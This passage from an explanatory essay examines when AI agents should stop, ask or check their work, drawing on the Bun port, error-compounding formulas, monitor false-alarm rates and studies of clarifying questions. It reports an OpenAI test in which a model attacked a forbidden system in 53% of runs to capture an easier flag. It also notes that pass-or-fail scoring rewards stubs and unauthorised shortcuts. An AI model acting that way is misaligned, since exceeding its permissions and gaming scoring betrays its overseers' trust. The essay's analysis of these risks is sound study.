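| After release | Users lose photos | The same 10 edits, an investigation, and photos that may be gone for good |

The finished service is worse than the original, because the old code at least retried some uploads. If nine out of ten invented settings failed at once and the tenth survived until step 12, the average repair would take 1.9 edits. More than half of that work would come from the one setting in ten that caused no immediate error. The number of invented settings is therefore a poor guide to the repair work unless we also know when each one is discovered.

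Something similar happened in the Bun port. Bun stores the overflow from its list of long file names in blocks, which each held 2,048 names in the original code. An agent set the size to 64 and left a comment saying the number was a placeholder until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. Although the program compiled and passed its whole test suite, the limit on file names had dropped from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached it. The smaller blocks also exposed an old bug that could now crash the program.

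### What the Bun port does not show

Bun's original code had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the port took 11 days. Bun was an unusually good candidate for automated work. Its test suite was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions, which Willison (2026) considers crucial to the project. On Linux, the suite had more than 60,000 tests, which made about 1.4 million checks. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change and looked for reasons it might fail. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

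By early July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and no longer did. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. At that rate, a port of this size had practically no chance of being free of errors. The compounding formula counts a task as failed if it contains any error, but here the compiler, tests and reviewers found most mistakes, and the team has fixed all 19 regressions.

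Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust omits the code inside `debug_assert!` from release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained a necessary step, so a feature worked during development but broke in the released program.

The port gives little evidence of how agents handle missing information, because the old program was a nearly complete specification. An agent that was unsure what a function should do could read the original. It rarely had to guess what the user wanted and never had to report that the task was impossible. Most software projects have fewer tests and no finished version to copy.

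Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, watched the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents running in the same folder overwrote each other's changes until he banned the commands responsible. The usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner counts regressions but not hallucinations or false reports, so we can't tell from the port how often either occurred. More regressions may appear as more people use the new version. Sumner also works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. The port is one successful project without a comparison group. It is good evidence that agents can complete a huge coding task when the checks are strong and someone supervises them, but not that they could do so with a vague request and few tests.

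### No credit for an honest failure

Checks that help agents learn to write working code can also discourage them from saying that a task can't be done. If a request contradicts itself or requires a feature that a library doesn't have, saying so may be the most useful reply. Pass-or-fail scoring gives that reply the same zero as broken code, so an agent trained this way has an incentive to try anything that might pass, including a stub or an unauthorised shortcut.

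OpenAI tested this temptation with very hard hacking problems. The agent succeeds by finding a flag, a hidden string that proves it broke into the target. OpenAI hid a second flag in a nearby system that was easier to break into but that the agent had no permission to attack. In a September 2026 run at maximum effort, without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into the forbidden system in 53.0% of cases and solved the assigned problem in 0.3%. Astra never attacked the forbidden system and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases.

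A scoring program that accepted either flag would have scored Sol at roughly 53% and Astra at 1.3%. One that accepted only the correct flag would have ranked Astra first, but given it no credit in the other 98.7% of cases, even when it stayed within its limits and admitted it had failed.

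## When should an agent stop, ask or check its work?

An agent should interrupt its work when the expected damage from carrying on outweighs the time and resources the interruption would take. Automatic checks often take little enough time and compute to run at every step. Questions take up a person's time, and in a test of eight models, allowing two questions per task gave about 70% of the benefit of allowing unlimited questions.

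### Catching errors before they spread

Under the basic compounding formula, an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps correctly. Suppose a check catches some of those errors and the agent repairs them before they do harm. If *e* is the error rate and *d* is the share of errors caught and repaired:

success over *n* steps = (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^*n*

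With *d* at 80%, the rate of remaining errors falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to 82%.

Checks also raise false alarms. If 1% of steps are wrong, and a check catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of correct steps, a run of 100 steps will average about five needless stops and 0.8 real catches. About six alarms in seven are false, because correct steps are 99 times as common as wrong ones.

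| Check | Success, 100 steps | Needless stops | Success, 1,000 steps | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 | 0.004% | 0 |
| Catches 80% of errors, flags 5% of correct steps | 82% | 5 | 13.5% | 50 |
| Same signal, made more sensitive: catches 98%, flags 33% | 98% | 33 | 82% | 330 |
| Better signal: catches 98%, flags 5% | 98% | 5 | 82% | 50 |

A check that works well for 100 steps is therefore inadequate for 1,000. Making it more sensitive restores the 82% chance of success, but the agent then stops needlessly on a third of its steps. This assumes that the check's scores for right and wrong steps each follow a bell curve. Restoring the 82% without so many needless stops requires a better signal, with an AUROC above 0.99 instead of about 0.96.

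The formula also holds only if the agent repairs every error the check catches. If it repairs only half of those errors, *d* is 40% and success over 100 steps is 55%. The agent may also need to do more than reread its own work. Chen and colleagues report that self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning without outside evidence, such as a test result.

### What an interruption is worth

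Let *q* be the probability that the agent is wrong about something, *L* the extra cost of discovering the mistake later instead of now, and *c* the cost of asking. Carrying on costs *q* × *L* on average. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when:

*q* × *L* > *c*

The agent should go ahead only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*/*L*. Suppose a question takes two minutes of someone's time (*c* = 2). If a mistake in a draft email takes ten minutes to fix (*L* = 10), the agent should go ahead when it is at least 80% sure. If a payment to the wrong account takes 1,000 minutes to recover, it should be at least 99.8% sure. When nobody can reverse an action, *L* is the whole loss, so the threshold can be higher still.

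In the photo-service example, finding the invented retry setting after step 12 took nine more edits than finding it after step 3. If asking about the setting takes as much effort as one edit, it is worthwhile when the setting has more than an 11% chance of being wrong. But if nine out of ten wrong settings cause an immediate error, a wrong setting adds only 0.9 edits on average. Asking is then never worthwhile, and the agent should start the service and see whether it runs.

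Saving the agent's state and restoring it after a mistake lowers *L*, but only to a limited extent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs, but that in 56 others the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo a message or payment it has already sent, and the agent may pay twice. Ordinary software can recognise and block a repeated request, but it may miss one from a language model, which writes the request afresh and may word it differently.

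Uncertainty alone doesn't justify asking a question, because the answer might not change what the agent does. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's value as the expected result of the best action after the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a user wants flight A and a 30% chance that they want flight B, and the right choice scores 1 point and the wrong one 0. Booking A immediately scores 0.7 on average and asking first scores 1, so the question's value is 0.3. If the user would be equally happy with either flight, the question's value is 0.

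The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions. It adapts to the stakes, which varied in these tests (a correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correct guess about an animal). However, it relies on the model's own probability estimates.

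### Voting on a million small steps

When the check is another run of the same model, a false alarm uses a little extra computation and doesn't interrupt anyone. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used such checks to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier tests, reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

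Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, for every move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call. Each prompt contained so little history that almost nothing in it could cause self-conditioning.

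For each move, the software collected answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each answer has a probability *p* of being right, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

At 99.9% accuracy per step, taking a single answer for each move gives practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes reduces wrong decisions to about one in a million and raises the chance of completing the puzzle to 35%. A lead of three votes reduces wrong decisions to one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. The team used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without an error.

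The number of votes needed per step grows slowly with task length, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*. The total number of votes therefore grows as *s* ln *s*. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the votes per step, so the whole task needs about 2,000 times as many votes. The puzzle took more than three million calls, though a short ordinary program could have solved it.

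Voting works only if the calls don't tend to produce the same mistake. When the team collected two answers to each of 10,000 random steps, no step had two wrong answers. In the full run, some steps were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The software therefore discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused. Discarding these replies hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

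Someone must also already know how to divide the task. Here the prompt supplied the strategy, and each move had one right answer that software could match exactly. If one call had to make several moves, the cost would grow exponentially with their number, because whole sequences rarely match. Most office and programming tasks don't come divided into steps like these. Voting also can't correct a false belief that every call shares, such as a wrong definition of "churned users". The experiment shows that step errors need not limit the length of a task once someone has worked out the right steps.

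### Estimating confidence during a run

An agent or its software needs some sign of trouble to stop a run that is going wrong. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) observes that existing methods usually judge confidence from the last action, and proposes using the token probabilities from the whole run. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared this approach with others on three small open coding models. The agents had up to ten turns to complete each task using Bash commands, SQL queries or Python. The table shows the AUROC of each signal for the largest model (14 billion parameters).

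| Signal | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall token probability | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Pattern of token probabilities over the run | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Internal activity at each action | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

For the last row, the team recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each action, averaged it across the run, and trained a simple classifier to predict success from the average. Signals of this quality still produce many false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.80 that caught 80% of failing runs would also flag about 36% of successful ones. Because the average covers the whole run, the estimate is available only at the end. It can help decide whether to deliver the result, but the experiment doesn't show that it could stop an agent at step 3.

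*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to warn of failure earlier. At every step, the model stated how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed. Reinforcement learning used the Brier score to reward confidence that matched the final outcome. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, with no loss of task success.

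Much of that improvement came from a drop in the model's average confidence, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. This was closer to the share of steps that belonged to successful attempts, which was only about 6% because failed attempts run longer. There was less improvement in how well confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%.

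The training helped the model recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An agent could use such a signal to decide near the start to hand over a task, but not to decide when to abandon one attempt and begin again. Predictions about individual attempts were better in TextWorld, a set of text adventures, but only in the first few steps. Signals that seem to work late in a run also need to be compared with a simple baseline. Over all steps in ALFWorld, just lowering the confidence score at every step predicted failure at least as well as the trained model did, again because failed attempts run longer.

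### How many questions are worth asking?

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from asking questions and how much those questions burden the user. It tested eight models on retail, airline, telecom and online-shopping tasks, with simulated users who revealed details only when asked. Each question used one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if unnecessary. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.8 questions per task. The scores under each limit are calculated from the published differences.

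| Questions allowed | Task score (0–100) | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 35.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 42.3 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 45.4 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 46.6 | 36% | 80% |
| No limit | 49.4 | 0% | 100% |

Allowing one question added about seven points, while allowing a third added only about one. A limit of three is better than no limit for a user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention.

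Models differed greatly in how much their questions helped. On the telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%, and a version of Dong and colleagues' rule didn't reduce it at all. When three GPT models used that rule with a fixed limit, they chose less valuable questions than with the limit alone. The rule is sound, but the models evidently didn't estimate its terms well enough in this setting.

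A better method was to have the model review each planned question against a record of what the user had already said. This cut attention cost by another 13% at the same limit, and the questions it removed were mostly low-value. Without the record, reviewing questions made results slightly worse. Agents also failed to ask about things they needed to know. In the shopping tasks, they discovered only 31% of the users' unstated requirements, even when they could ask unlimited questions.

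Other studies also find many wasted questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, 24% of 609 questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something already stated. Asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five. The worse results were partly due to the simulated user, because 9% of its answers contradicted the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) raised success on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21% by allowing a moderate number of questions, but allowing more than 16 lengthened the work without improving results. In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a model trained to choose questions matched GPT-5's success rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

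Agents can adjust to how busy a user is if the prompt includes that information. In *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with missing details, each question Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked improved its results more when the prompt described the user as a busy executive than when it described someone waiting to help.

Nearly all these users are simulated, and they reply immediately. Real people may answer late, misunderstand the question or not know what they want.

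### When to ask

An agent can ask a useful question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a detail from each task and supplied it at a chosen point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks that required outside tools and took 6 to 20 actions.

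| When the agent received the detail | Goal was unclear | Input was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An unclear goal affects almost everything the agent does, so clarifying it helps much less once the agent has acted on a guess. Missing input, such as which file to use, affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by searching. Supplying the input near the end led to worse results than never supplying it, perhaps because the agent disrupted nearly finished work.

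Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their data don't fully support this. On a set of coding tasks, learning a missing constraint after 90% of the run raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. Some of their averages are based on very few tasks.

When the agents could choose whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through, much too late to clarify a goal. All three models are old, so newer ones may time their questions better.

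### When trying is better than asking

Frequent stops move work from the agent to people. In the 1,000-step example, 50 needless stops at three minutes each take up two and a half hours of someone's day. If the agent waits half an hour for each reply, the run takes 25 hours longer. A person who finds that six alarms in seven are false may also start approving everything, including the real errors.

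A cautious agent can also complete fewer tasks. Before the confidence training, Hathidara's agent completed about 20 of every 100 household tasks. On the quarter of tasks where it was most confident, it succeeded 56% of the time. If it had attempted only those, it would have completed 14 tasks instead of 20, failed at 11 instead of 80 and handed back 75. If we ignore the work of handling the returned tasks, the cautious policy is better only when the harm from a failure is more than about a tenth of the benefit from a success. Failures do little harm in a simulation that can be reset, so the agent should attempt every task there.

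Trying is also better than asking when errors show up quickly and the agent can repair them itself. Sumner's agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors while porting Bun. Asking him about each one would have been pointless because the compiler was a faster and more reliable source of answers.

Asking is better when only the user has the answer and a wrong guess would look right, as with a company's own definition of "churned users". If the user doesn't know either, the agent should stop and say what is missing or, if the work is easy to undo, continue with a clearly labeled guess.

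Many tasks include some decisions an agent can make alone and some it should ask about. An agent asked to clean up a customer database can write its script and test it on a copy without interrupting anyone. It should ask at the start which records count as duplicates, and ask for approval before it deletes anything from the real database.
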